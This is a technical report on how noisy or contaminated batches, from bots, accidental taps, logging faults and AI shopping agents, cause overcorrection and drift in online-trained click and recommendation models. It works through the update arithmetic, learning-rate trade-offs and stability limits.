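# How noisy batches cause overcorrection and drift in continually updated predictive models

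## How a model learns from a stream, and what counts as bad data

A continually updated model, also called an online-learned model, is a predictive model whose weights (the numbers that turn its inputs into a prediction) keep changing while it is in service. Its operators train it on new data and deploy the updated version, often within an hour. Such models rank videos, pick the next song in a stream and estimate the chance that a person will click an advert. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described a Google system in which the predicted click probability helped determine which adverts appeared beside a search, in what order and at what price.

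These models train on their own users' behaviour, as logged by the service. Anything in the log can therefore affect the weights, including bot clicks and accidental taps.

### One turn of the cycle

For example, a model might predict whether a person will tap an advert on their phone. It receives a list of inputs, x, which might include the type of device, the hour, the advert and the person's recent history, and returns the probability of a tap, say p = 0.02. After the phone shows the advert, the service logs the outcome as y = 1 if the person taps it, or y = 0 if a waiting period passes without a tap. A program then joins the outcome to the inputs the model had at the time and groups the example with other recent ones into a batch.

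During training, the loss function measures how wrong each prediction was. Squared error, (p − y)², is a common choice when the outcome is a quantity such as seconds watched. Log loss, −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), is the usual choice for probabilities. It is much larger when the outcome is surprising. At p = 0.02, the loss is about 0.02 for a non-click and about 3.9 for a click.

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent steps the other way:

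w_new = w_old − η · g

Here g is the gradient averaged over the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far one update moves the weights. The method is "stochastic" because g comes from a small sample of events and is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all of them.

Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. McMahan and colleagues give the gradient of its log loss on one example as (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of a click, y is 1 for a click and 0 for a non-click, and x is the vector of inputs. When p = 0.02, a click contributes −0.98x and a non-click contributes 0.02x, so 49 non-clicks cancel one click. One click in 50 is 2%, so the updates on similar examples average to zero when the predicted rate equals the logged rate. This agreement between average predicted probability and observed frequency is called calibration.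 The gradient calibrates the model only to the log, including any errors the log contains.

Under log loss, the factor (p − y) never exceeds 1 in size. The gradient of squared error grows in proportion to the error, so it has no limit when the predicted quantity is unbounded. Suppose a model predicts one minute of watching. If someone watches for two minutes, the error is 60 seconds. If a phone is left playing overnight for eight hours, the error is 28,740 seconds, and the update moves the weights 479 times as far.

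The learning rate η also determines how much the latest batch counts relative to earlier data. A standard schedule shrinks η over time, for instance as 1/√t after t examples, which suits data whose underlying patterns don't change. Google's system kept a separate, shrinking rate for each weight, so a weight tied to a rarely seen input took larger steps than one that had been updated many times. With a constant rate, the newest batch can always move the weights as much as any earlier batch could.

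### Updates every ten minutes

Two 2026 reports from the streaming service Yandex Music describe the cycle running at close to this pace. The more detailed one, the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), covers a recommender that chooses the next track. A program groups listening events by user into sessions and keeps each session open for at least 15 minutes to include late reactions. Filters drop suspected fraud and bot traffic. The program then rebuilds the listening history the model had when it made each recommendation, since otherwise the gradient would be computed for a situation the model never faced. A trainer takes the finished examples from a queue, and the serving machines receive new weights every ten minutes. The learning rate is constant in this online stage.

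SONA is trained to generate the identifiers of tracks people liked or played and to reproduce the scores of a larger model, which is a more elaborate objective than click prediction. Its optimiser also rescales and limits the raw gradient, but the training loop is the same as the one just described.

SONA has a ten-minute delivery schedule, but the median time from a listener's action to a served model that has trained on it is 45 minutes, and the 99th percentile is 60 minutes. If a faulty event occurs at noon, its effect typically reaches listeners at about 12:45. By then, the pipeline already holds another 45 minutes of events, some of which may share the fault.

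*Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Tikhonovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar schedule for a closely related model. The model is updated every ten minutes, and each update takes tens of minutes to complete, so the served model has typically trained on events less than an hour old.

An update may change only some of a model's weights. Recommenders keep most of their weights in embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for each user, item or other category, and a batch changes only the rows for the categories that occur in it. Even so, *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 10% of the embedding weights in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes.

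### Why operators accept the risk

*Trinity* (2026), which describes a recommender for new users, warns that updates driven by noisy or unstable samples can make the live service worse. Operators still update often because a model that isn't updated also gets worse.

Most measurements of that decay use AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked example above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Yu and colleagues replayed logged traffic and compared models updated every ten minutes with models left alone. Over one hour, AUC was between 0.19% and 2.24% lower for the models left alone, depending on the data set. These differences matter in this industry, where even gains of well under 0.1% count as worth having.

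An earlier experiment suggests that more frequent updates bring diminishing gains. In *Monolith*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) simulated online training on a public set of advert clicks. Average AUC was about 79.43 without online training, 79.66 when the serving model received new weights every five hours, 79.78 when it received them every hour, and 79.80 when it received them every half hour. Most of the improvement came from introducing five-hourly updates, while moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added 0.02. The same paper reports a far larger gain, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days, from a live test of online against batch training on one of ByteDance's advertising models.

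How fast a model goes stale depends heavily on the product. In live-stream selling, the scene or the goods on offer can change within minutes while the broadcast keeps the same identity (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *TAGR*). Other advertising models age slowly. When Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026, *X-split Argus*) froze the weights of a click model, its advantage over the production system fell by only about 0.05 percentage points a day, so they retrain it daily. A search-advertising model in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) lost 3.40 points of its gain when its weights were six months old.

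This is partly because a model can get fresh information through its inputs as well as through updates to its weights. Ploshkin and colleagues kept feeding each user's latest actions to the frozen model as inputs, and a model with fresh inputs can still work adequately with older weights. That weakens the general case for ten-minute updates. The Gryphon-v2 trial does not settle that case either, because it replaced a whole recommendation system at once and, according to Lipkina and colleagues, cannot isolate what the online updates contributed.

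### Scoring a model on a moving stream

A model that never stops training has no natural pause for evaluation. The usual solution is test-then-train evaluation, also known as prequential evaluation or progressive validation. The model makes a prediction for each new example, which is scored against the outcome before the model trains on that example. The score therefore reflects performance on the newest data, as in live service.

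Log loss can rise even when the model has not got any worse. If 2% of adverts get clicks, a model that gives every advert a 2% probability has an average log loss of 0.098. If the true rate rises to 3% and the model predicts 3%, its loss rises to 0.135. McMahan and colleagues therefore ignored absolute values and compared each model with a baseline on the same data.

Some outcomes also arrive late. A skipped song registers in seconds, but a person may buy a product days after seeing the advert. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of card fraud that comes to light only after weeks. An operator who waits for every outcome trains on old data, but stopping the wait early records late buyers as people who declined, which adds false examples to the training data.

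Scoring a model only on examples whose outcomes are known can bias the result. Prati and de Faria propose counting each pending example according to the model's predicted probabilities until its outcome arrives. The error of this estimate depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, so the estimate is least reliable just after bad data has disturbed the model. In their experiments, the method recovered recall, the share of actual positives the model identifies, in some real settings, but only partly corrected other measures.

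### How the world changes

Distribution shift is any change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(X, Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies these shifts by which part of the distribution changes. Advert clicks can illustrate each type.

- **Covariate shift** changes P(X), the mix of inputs, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose phone users click 3% of adverts and desktop users 1%. One evening phones rise from half the traffic to 80%. The overall click rate goes from 2% to 2.6%, though no group behaves differently.
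- **Label shift** changes P(Y), the frequency of outcomes, while P(X|Y) stays the same. Before a holiday twice as many people are in the mood to buy, but those who click look just like those who clicked before, and so do those who do not.
- **Concept drift** changes P(Y|X), the relation between inputs and outcomes. The same people see the same advert, but the product has sold out and they stop clicking.

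Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift call for different responses. Under covariate shift, a model that already predicts the right click rates for phones and desktops needs no new weights. But real models are only approximately right, and the group that dominates a batch also dominates the gradient, so the weights still move. Label shift multiplies the odds of a click by the same factor for every kind of user, so a logistic model can correct for it by changing only its intercept. Concept drift can require relearning any part of the model, and detecting it usually takes outcomes as well as inputs.

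In this report, "concept drift" means only a change in P(Y|X), but usage varies. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), for instance, applies the term to any change in the joint distribution and calls a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".

### Contamination

Contamination consists of examples that do not come from the process the model is meant to predict. The standard description is a mixture that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

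observed data = (1 − e)P + eQ

P is the process to be learned, Q is the unwanted source, and e is the share of examples that come from Q. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) allows Q to be any distribution.

A small e can do a lot of damage when the real events are rare. If people click 2% of adverts and 1% of the traffic comes from bots that click everything, the logged click rate is 0.99 × 2% + 1% = 2.98%. A model trained on this log will predict nearly 50% more clicks than people make, yet it will look well calibrated because its predictions match the log. If the bots spread their clicks evenly, AUC may barely change, since raising every prediction together preserves the ranking.

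*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that under Huber's model with constant e, no method is guaranteed to converge on the truth, however large the sample. In the advert example, an analyst who knows that 1% of traffic is bad, but not how it behaves, can only narrow the human click rate to between 2.0% (if the bad traffic always clicks) and 3.0% (if it never does). Doing better requires knowing something about Q, and natural restrictions on it lead to better guarantees. The formula also treats e as fixed, but in a stream, a clean hour can be followed by a batch that is one-fifth bots.

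An outlier is a single example far from what the model expects, and it isn't necessarily contamination. A genuine purchase by someone who normally never buys is an outlier, and the model should learn from it. A bot that imitates an average user contaminates the data without producing outliers. Drift can also occur without outliers. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) tested drift detectors, which are statistical procedures that flag a change in a stream, on samples built only from normal data points in altered proportions, so that only the collection as a whole had changed.

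A model should adapt to drift but not to contamination, yet both raise its error. For the earlier model that predicts a 2% click rate, the logged rate could rise to 2.98% because bots arrive or because people really start clicking that often. Either way, 10,000 adverts shown yield about 298 clicks where the model predicted 200, and the average log loss climbs from 0.098 to 0.136. If the clicks fall on similar inputs, the gradient is the same too. Following it is correct if people's behaviour has changed, but if the extra clicks come from bots it is an overcorrection, because it moves the weights further than the evidence about real people warrants.

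*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) calls the combination of outliers and drift a "Chicken-and-Egg" dilemma. Cleaning the data requires an up-to-date model of what is normal, which in turn requires clean data. Waiting may help tell outliers from drift, because a burst of bot activity can stop within the hour while a lasting change in taste continues. But in Yu and colleagues' experiment, an hour without updates reduced the models' AUC by up to 2.24%.

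## Where the contamination comes from

People who build click bots usually have a target. *Real-Time Detection of Robotic Traffic in Online Advertising* (Muralidhar, Chitlangia and colleagues, 2023) lists known motives at Amazon, such as lifting a product in the search rankings or draining a competitor's advertising budget. Either aim concentrates the false clicks on a few items.

### Traces in the log

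Suppose a new advert has had 1,000 showings and 20 clicks, and a script loads it 30 more times and clicks each time. The advert's logged click rate jumps from 2% to 4.9%, but in a batch of a million events with the same 2% click rate, those 30 clicks raise the average only to 2.003%. An operator who watches the batch average will miss them, while most of their effect falls on the advert's own row in the embedding table. The clicks are also correlated because they come from one script, so they are evidence about the script rather than the advert. Each still gets full weight in the averaged gradient, as if it came from a different person.

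Click farms, which organise people to click, also concentrate clicks on a few items, but with human timing and ordinary devices. Automated traffic can also lower a click rate. A crawler that loads adverts without clicking adds false non-clicks, and Google's list of invalid activity includes ad showings that someone generates to lower an advertiser's click rate, according to PPC Land's *Invalid traffic*.

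Accidental taps depend mostly on where an advert sits on the screen and little on what it shows. If 1% of showings end in an accidental tap, an advert that 3% of people want to open has a recorded tap rate of about 4%, and one that 1% want to open has a rate of about 2%. The better advert's rate is then twice the other's instead of three times. The adverts still rank in the same order, but where the predicted probability helps set prices, the weaker one looks twice as attractive as it is.

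Logging faults arise in the operator's own software, and their effect follows from the gradient (p − y)x. If a feature goes blank and reaches the trainer as zero, the gradient for its weight is also zero, so that weight stays the same while the others shift to make up for its missing contribution. If a feature freezes, for example with the hour stuck at noon, the model learns evening behaviour as if it occurred at noon. Logging every event twice doesn't change the average gradient, but the batch then has only half as many distinct events as records. Logging only the clicks twice turns 20 clicks in 1,000 showings into 40 in 1,020, which raises the logged click rate from 2% to 3.9%.

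Outcome data can also go missing. Muralidhar and colleagues describe this problem in SLIDR, a model that Amazon uses to detect clicks by bots and retrains periodically. SLIDR's training treats purchases as evidence that visitors are human. If the purchase data for one hour fail to load, the training set has no clicks labelled human for that hour, and the retrained model flags far more of that hour's clicks as robotic. The team now stops a training run unless every hour of the training week has a minimum number of clicks and a minimum share of human labels.

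### How much traffic is automated

Estimates of the automated share of web traffic in 2025 and 2026 range from about a quarter to well over half. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, which sells bot protection, attributed 26.5% of traffic across more than 75,000 customer sites to bots and AI agents between July 2025 and June 2026. Fastly, which delivers web content for other sites, found that 48% of requests came from unwanted bots and 1% from wanted ones. Business Standard's *Bots dominate web traffic as AI reshapes online threat landscape* reports that the security firm Thales attributed 53% of traffic in 2025 to bots, including 13 percentage points from verified bots. Shrivastava's *AI bots are reshaping the internet as human traffic loses dominance* reports that Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a fifth of the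 web, put the automated share of web requests at 57.5% in June 2026.

Thales estimates that bot traffic overtook human traffic in 2023, while Cloudflare puts the change in June 2026. According to Fortune (2026), there is no standard way to measure bot traffic because no single provider has access to activity across the whole web.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell defences against bots, and they count web requests rather than training examples. A crawler that copies a shop's catalogue makes thousands of requests and may never load an advert. Cloudflare's report *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, attributes 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose the company can identify to the collection of AI training data. But some bots produce the events that recommenders learn from. Fastly describes bots that visit product pages and add goods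 to shopping carts, which makes clicks, time on page and conversion rates less reliable measures of demand.

AI agents that browse on a person's behalf are a small but growing share of AI-driven traffic. The security firm HUMAN found that they made up 1.7% of it at the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *AI-driven traffic is the fastest-growing category of internet traffic*. DataDome found that AI traffic of all kinds grew by 82.3% in a year, while human traffic grew by 13.2%. AI visits to login pages rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026, which suggests that more agents are checking orders and handling accounts.

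Engineers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and doesn't sell bot defences, attribute 35% of page views to bots. This figure is closer to what a training log would show. Pew Research Center puts non-human views in 2025 at more than 88 billion.

### The share of clicks and views that is invalid

The advertising industry calls the events it tries to exclude "invalid traffic", a term that covers bots and click farms but also the second click of an accidental double-click. The Media Rating Council, the industry's US auditing body, avoids the word "fraud" because intent is not always discernible, according to its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025).

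The measured share of invalid traffic is far lower for ad impressions than for clicks. PPC Land cites Integral Ad Science, a verification company, which found about 1.2% of impressions invalid before the 2026 football World Cup and 1.1% after it began. Lunio found 17.62% of LinkedIn clicks invalid in the first quarter of 2026. It found 3.07% of clicks invalid on retailers' Google search campaigns in the second quarter, or 5.28% where the campaigns used Google's AI Max feature.

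Both kinds of figure could be true of the same log. If people click 2% of the adverts they see, and bots account for 1% of showings but click 42% of what they load, bots produce 17.5% of all clicks. The figures also come from different samples, since the low ones cover campaigns that already pay for protection.

Reported counts also change when detection changes. Google revised three of its metrics in July 2025 and expected the revision to roughly double some reported counts of invalid showings, with no change in the traffic itself. An operator who trains on a filtered log needs to know what share of the remaining events is invalid. None of these figures measures that share, because they count only the events that a detector caught.

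### How detectors label a click

Operators remove the simplest invalid traffic with lists of data-centre addresses and declared crawlers. These lists match addresses and browser labels, which the visitor's machine supplies and can forge. Catching bots that imitate people takes statistical analysis, but a detector trained to do this lacks reliable labels because nobody can confidently tell whether a person or a bot made most clicks.

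SLIDR's developers use proxy labels, marking a click as human if it led to a purchase or if the customer ranks highest for recent, frequent and high-value buying. They label every other click "robotic", including those of ordinary people who looked but did not buy. A neural network then scores each new click, using features such as the rate of clicks from the same user, the number of users behind the same internet address and whether the visitor has logged in. Because the "robotic" label covers people who did not buy, the score is best read as a measure of how little a click resembles a buyer's. The developers set the cut-off by the false positive rate, the share of human clicks that the detector wrongly flags, which they estimate from purchasing clicks.

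A false positive costs the ad seller the price of one click. Muralidhar and colleagues show that the lost revenue is at most FPR/(1 − FPR) times actual revenue, where FPR is the false positive rate. The loss is therefore at most about 1% of actual revenue when the FPR is 1%, and about 5.3% when it is 5%.

When a model trains on the filtered log, each false positive removes a genuine example. If a filter deletes 5% of human clicks but keeps all the ad impressions, a true click rate of 2% becomes 1.9%. The losses can also differ between types of traffic. With a single cut-off, SLIDR flagged too few clicks on desktop computers and too many in the mobile app, so the team gave each type of traffic its own cut-off. The measured false-positive rate may also be too low. It relies on purchasing clicks being similar to other human clicks, but a person who browses heavily without buying probably looks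 more like a bot than a buyer does.

Amazon ran many detectors side by side, and a flag from any one of them voided a click. Each new detector therefore added its own false positives, while a rule that two must agree let too many bots through. Gandhi, Som and colleagues, in *Decision Layer*, a 2023 workshop paper, trained a further model to combine the detectors' verdicts. They had two kinds of label for human clicks:

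- **Weak labels** come from any order in the same session. They arrive almost at once, but the buyer may cancel, or a bot may be sharing a hijacked account.
- **Strong labels** come from purchases that match the clicked advert. They are more reliable and arrive about two days late.

The combining model updates twice an hour, once on each kind of label, with a limit on how much a weak label can change the weights. Gandhi and colleagues compared it with the existing system during a normal period and during one when a faulty release had caused a detector to give wrong results.

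| Method | Change in false positives, normal period | Change in false positives, faulty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Strong labels, retrained daily | −31.5% | −38.8% |
| Weak labels, updated hourly | −37.2% | −40.1% |
| Both, updated hourly | −36.6% | −50.8% |
| Both, with no limit on weak labels | −10.4% | −36.1% |

With strong labels, weak labels and the limit on weak labels all in use, detection of two groups of near-certain bots fell by 0.7% to 1.4%. Gandhi and colleagues credit the normal-period gain to the strong labels, but weak labels alone did just as well in that period. Combining the two helped when a detector failed. The limit on weak labels mattered in both periods, and most of the normal-period gain disappeared without it. The test covers one retailer and relies on the same purchase-based estimate of false positives as SLIDR.

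Later claims are harder to assess. In August 2025, Google said that detection based on its Gemini models had reduced deceptive practices by 40%, but this figure does not measure how many genuine clicks the system rejected.

Reliable labels often take longer than two days to arrive. Industry rules allow corrections for sophisticated invalid traffic until 14 days after a campaign ends, and Google's automated reviews go back 60 days. Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually high traffic that looked human, mostly from Brazil. It updated its detection, reclassified the data for March to August, and found that much of the excess in May and June came from bots built to evade detection, NDTV reported. A recommender that delivers new weights within the hour would have trained on such events for months before anyone relabelled them.

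### When an AI agent does the shopping

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon when its user asks. According to the complaint, as quoted by PPC Land, Amazon has to filter out the assistant's ad views before billing advertisers, because they pay for people to see their ads. Amazon also alleged that Comet sent the same browser label as Google's Chrome, which made its visits look like a person's.

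On August 4, 2026, a US appeals court lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. It held that the agent is a tool and that the shopper is the one accessing the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court was interpreting computer-crime law, and its ruling does not settle how to count an agent's clicks. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" agents among the grey areas of invalid traffic. The council expects to complete new standards in early 2027.

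Whether a record contaminates a predictive model's data depends on which process the model should predict. Suppose an AI assistant opens a dozen product pages, clicks two adverts and buys one kettle. A model of whether people click adverts should not learn from those two clicks, because AI agents choose by different rules. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) ran agents on a copy of a news site. The agents never scrolled beyond two screens and clicked banners only where the page also carried text labels or button overlays that software can read. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents without robust ad detection clicked 86% of deceptive pop-ups.

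A model that forecasts sales should learn from the kettle sale, since a real customer paid for it, and deleting the agent's session would make the forecast worse. But the same session contaminates the click model's data, so a shop that runs both models needs a different filter for each.

Purchases by agents also weaken any detector that treats a purchase as evidence of a person. Muralidhar and colleagues knew in 2023 that some robots made purchases, but judged that these robots did not substantially change the measured false positive rate. That judgement may not hold as more people let agents pay for things.

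### Mixed populations

A mixed population is traffic that pools groups with different outcome rates. Its overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the traffic, so it can change when the shares change, even if no group's rate does.

For example, suppose people click 2.5% of the adverts they see on a site and AI agents click 0.5%. Over some months, the share of adverts shown to agents grows from 4% to 20%.

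| Per 100,000 showings | Click rate | Clicks when agents are 4% | Clicks when agents are 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.5% | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Agents | 0.5% | 20 | 100 |
| All traffic | | 2,420 (2.42%) | 2,100 (2.10%) |

The overall click rate falls by 13%, though neither group has changed its behaviour. If one of the model's inputs identifies agents, this is covariate shift, as in the earlier example of the evening when phones took over from desktops.

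If the agents send the same browser label as people and nothing else in the inputs separates them, the click rate for those inputs falls from 2.42% to 2.10%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is concept drift with respect to the model's inputs. A model that follows the change stays well calibrated overall, but it predicts a click rate 0.4 percentage points too low for people and more than four times the true rate for agents.

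## How one bad batch moves the weights

The smallest continually updated model has a single weight, w, which is its estimate of the click rate. After each batch, the trainer compares w with m, the click rate in that batch. If the loss is half the squared error, ½(w − m)², its gradient is w − m, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate h gives

w_new = w − h(w − m) = (1 − h)w + hm

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest batch. With h = 0.1, the latest batch counts for 10%, the one before it for 9%, the one before that for 8.1%, and so on. Production models have far more weights, but a small disturbance to them follows much the same arithmetic.

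### A jump that fades and a bias that stays

Suppose people click 2% of adverts and the estimate is right. Then a batch arrives in which bots account for 5% of showings and click half of them. The batch average is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 4.4%. With h = 0.1, the estimate becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 4.4% = 2.24%, which is 12% too high.

If the following batches are clean, each one multiplies the excess by 0.9. The excess halves in about seven batches and falls to a tenth in about 22. At one batch every ten minutes, halving takes a little over an hour and falling to a tenth takes a little under four hours.

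If the bots stay, the estimate reaches 3.1% after six batches and eventually settles at 4.4%. The bias then remains for as long as the bots do, because the prediction matches the log and the updates don't correct it.

Short bursts can also add up to a lasting bias. If one batch in ten has the same contamination, the estimate never gets back to 2% before the next burst. It moves between 2.14% and 2.37% and averages 2.24%.

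A lower learning rate makes the jump smaller but the recovery slower. With h = 0.01, the bad batch adds 0.024 percentage points, but the excess takes 69 clean batches to halve. The total excess over all later batches is 2.4 percentage points at either learning rate. The sum of the squared excesses is about ten times smaller at the lower rate, which matters because squared error counts one large mistake more heavily than many small ones with the same total.

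### Noise against lag

Even clean batches vary. In a batch of 10,000 showings with a true click rate of 2%, chance alone gives the batch average a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Some of this sampling noise gets into the estimate. If v is the variance of the batch average and V is the variance of the estimate, and the batches are independent, one update turns V into (1 − h)²V + h²v. The variance stops changing when

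V = h/(2 − h) × v

A higher learning rate therefore makes the estimate noisier, but it also shortens the lag behind real changes. If the true rate rises steadily by d per batch, the estimate eventually lags it by d/h. The table shows both effects, in percentage points except for the third column.

| Learning rate h | Jump after the bad batch | Batches to close half the gap after a real change | Lag if the true rate rises by 0.01 per batch | Standard deviation from sampling noise |
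|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 69 | 1.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.081 |

With 10,000 showings per batch and h = 0.1, the jump of 0.24 is more than seven standard deviations, so it is easy to detect. But a single advert may have only 100 showings in a batch. Sampling noise then gives its estimate a standard deviation of 0.32, larger than the jump.

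A learning rate that shrinks over time would eventually remove the noise, but the model would also stop adapting. According to *Performance Limits of Stochastic Sub-Gradient Learning, Part I* (2015), a constant rate lets the model keep tracking changes, but the noise never goes away.

How high should a constant rate be? Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, bounds the total squared error of this kind of update by a sum of three terms. One comes from the starting error, one from noise, and one from the movement of the target. For the click-rate tracker, the noise term grows as h/(2 − h) and the movement term shrinks as 1/h². If the tracker starts at the right value, a simplified form of the bound is smallest at

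h = (2D/v)^(1/3)

where D is the average squared change in the true rate per batch. With noise of 0.14 points and changes of 0.01 points per batch, h comes to about 0.22. Because of the cube root, the noise variance has to grow eightfold before the recommended rate halves. In a one-weight model with normally distributed noise, and over a certain range of drift speeds, Khodadadian proves that no method can beat a well-chosen constant rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. This holds even for methods that can look at later data. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) finds a similar sum of noise and drift for models with many weights.

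The formula has no term for contamination, and it isn't obvious where to count it. If an operator treats a burst of bot clicks as noise, v goes up and the formula gives a lower learning rate, but treating it as a real change raises D and gives a higher one.

The noise formula also assumes that the errors in successive batches are unrelated, but a bot campaign may last for many batches. Khodadadian works out the effect of correlation. If the errors in neighbouring batches have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the estimate at h = 0.1 is 9.5 times what it would be with independent errors. This calculation still assumes that the errors average zero. Bots that only add clicks shift the average, and no learning rate above zero removes that shift.

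An operator who doesn't know v or D can run several trackers at once, with learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and give more weight to those that have predicted well. For 1,000 batches, Khodadadian's version needs 11 trackers. But it scores them on extra observations that are correct on average, which a contaminated log doesn't provide. If the trackers were scored on the log, the fastest would look best during a long bot attack because it would match the bots' clicks soonest. The operator could instead score them on a small audited sample of traffic.

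The learning rate alone cannot make a model both quick to adapt and resistant to outliers. In *Online Robust and Adaptive Learning from Data Streams*, Fukushima, Nitanda and Yamanishi (2020) therefore add a second setting, a threshold above which the algorithm discards an update. Their analysis assumes abrupt changes and uniformly distributed noise, which poorly describes bots that target particular adverts.

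### Overshoot and the stability limit

The gradient in the click-rate example grows by one unit for every unit of error. In general, this rate is the curvature of the loss, *a*. An update with learning rate *h* multiplies the error by 1 − *ha*. The table shows how an initial error of 0.24 percentage points changes over three clean batches.

| ha | Multiplier | Error after one, two and three batches |
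|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.216, 0.194, 0.175 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.12, 0.06, −0.03 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.24, 0.24, −0.24 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.36, 0.54, −0.81 |

At ha = 1, the latest batch alone determines the weights. Between 1 and 2, the model overshoots, so the error changes sign at every batch while shrinking. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than the one it was meant to fix, and the model diverges even on clean data. A bad batch can supply the initial error, but it doesn't cause the instability.

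The variance that noise causes in the weights is ha/(2 − ha) times the variance of the batch's own best value. This factor is 3 at ha = 1.5 and 19 at ha = 1.9, so a model close to the limit can have very unsteady weights without diverging.

Curvature depends on the data, so a stable learning rate can become unstable without anyone changing it. For a model that predicts wx from a single input x, the curvature of half the squared error is the average of x². If a logging fault switches the input from minutes to seconds, the input becomes 60 times larger and the curvature 3,600 times larger. The learning rate times the curvature, ha, could then rise from a safe 0.001 to an unstable 3.6.

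In logistic regression, the curvature also depends on the predicted probability p, through the factor p(1 − p). This factor is about 0.02 when p is 2% and 0.25 when p is 50%, so a shift in traffic toward events with much higher click rates can bring the model closer to instability. But because log loss limits the size of each gradient when the inputs are bounded, the weights of an unstable logistic model tend to oscillate rather than grow without bound.

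A model with many weights has a different curvature in each direction. The steepest direction sets the highest safe learning rate, and the flattest directions recover most slowly. *Improving Training Stability for Multitask Ranking Models in Recommender Systems* (Tang, Sathiamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with curvatures of 20 and 1, where training becomes unstable at a learning rate of 2/20 = 0.1. At a rate of 0.09, each update reverses the error in the steep direction and shrinks it by only a fifth, while the error in the flat direction takes more than seven updates to halve.

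Tang and colleagues work on YouTube's ranking model, which never converges because it trains on data in roughly chronological order. They use a high learning rate to keep up with new data. They suspect that sudden changes in the data make the loss steeper, which would make large updates riskiest when the model most needs to adapt.

An optimiser with momentum steps along a running average of past gradients instead of the latest one. According to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), if each update keeps a share β of the old average, the limit on ha rises from 2 to 2(1 + β)/(1 − β). At the common setting β = 0.9, the limit is 38. But old gradients point towards where the target used to be, and *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that momentum can be a disadvantage when the target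 keeps moving.

### Weights that wander

If the curvature is close to zero, an error barely shrinks with each update. With a = 0.001 and h = 0.1, the error takes about 6,900 updates to halve, or 48 days at one update every ten minutes.

A bad batch can leave lasting errors in the embeddings of rarely seen items. If bots attack an advert and the campaign then stops, the advert's embedding row keeps its wrong value until the advert runs again. Clean traffic on other adverts doesn't correct that row, so the error can remain weeks after the contamination has ended.

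Ordinary sampling noise also builds up in nearly flat directions, because each batch moves the weights a little and almost nothing pulls them back towards the best value. The weights follow something close to a random walk, so their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates. After 100 independent nudges of equal size, they are typically ten nudges away. Contamination that always pushes the same way moves them 100 nudges in the same number of updates, so a small steady bias eventually shifts the weights further than much larger random noise does.

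A drifting weight may do no visible harm at first. Suppose nearly everyone who uses an app on a television does so in the evening. The model needs the right total for the "television" and "evening" weights, but the data contain little information about how to divide it between them. One weight can drift up while the other drifts down, and predictions stay the same. The error appears only when people start using the television app in the morning.

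### Populations that take turns

Clean data can also keep a model moving. Suppose one group of users clicks 3% of adverts and another clicks 1%, and the model receives ten batches from one group, then ten from the other, repeatedly. With h = 0.1, the estimate eventually swings between about 1.5% and 2.5%, but with h = 0.01 it moves only between about 1.95% and 2.05%.

The error is largest just after a switch. At the end of a 3% block, the model with h = 0.1 predicts about 2.5%, but the next group of people clicks only 1% of the time. The model's average prediction over the full cycle is still 2%, matching the average click rate, so a calibration report covering the whole cycle would not show the error.

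The lower learning rate makes the estimate steadier but not more accurate. Over a block, the average gap between the prediction and the current group's true rate is 1.00 percentage point with h = 0.01 and 0.97 with h = 0.1. The model with h = 0.1 is wrong because it keeps changing its estimate too late, while the model with h = 0.01 hardly changes its estimate at all.

Longer blocks produce larger swings in the estimate. With a batch every ten minutes and a switch every 12 hours, each block has 72 batches. With h = 0.1, the estimate moves between almost exactly 1% and 3%. With h = 0.01, it moves between about 1.65% and 2.35%.

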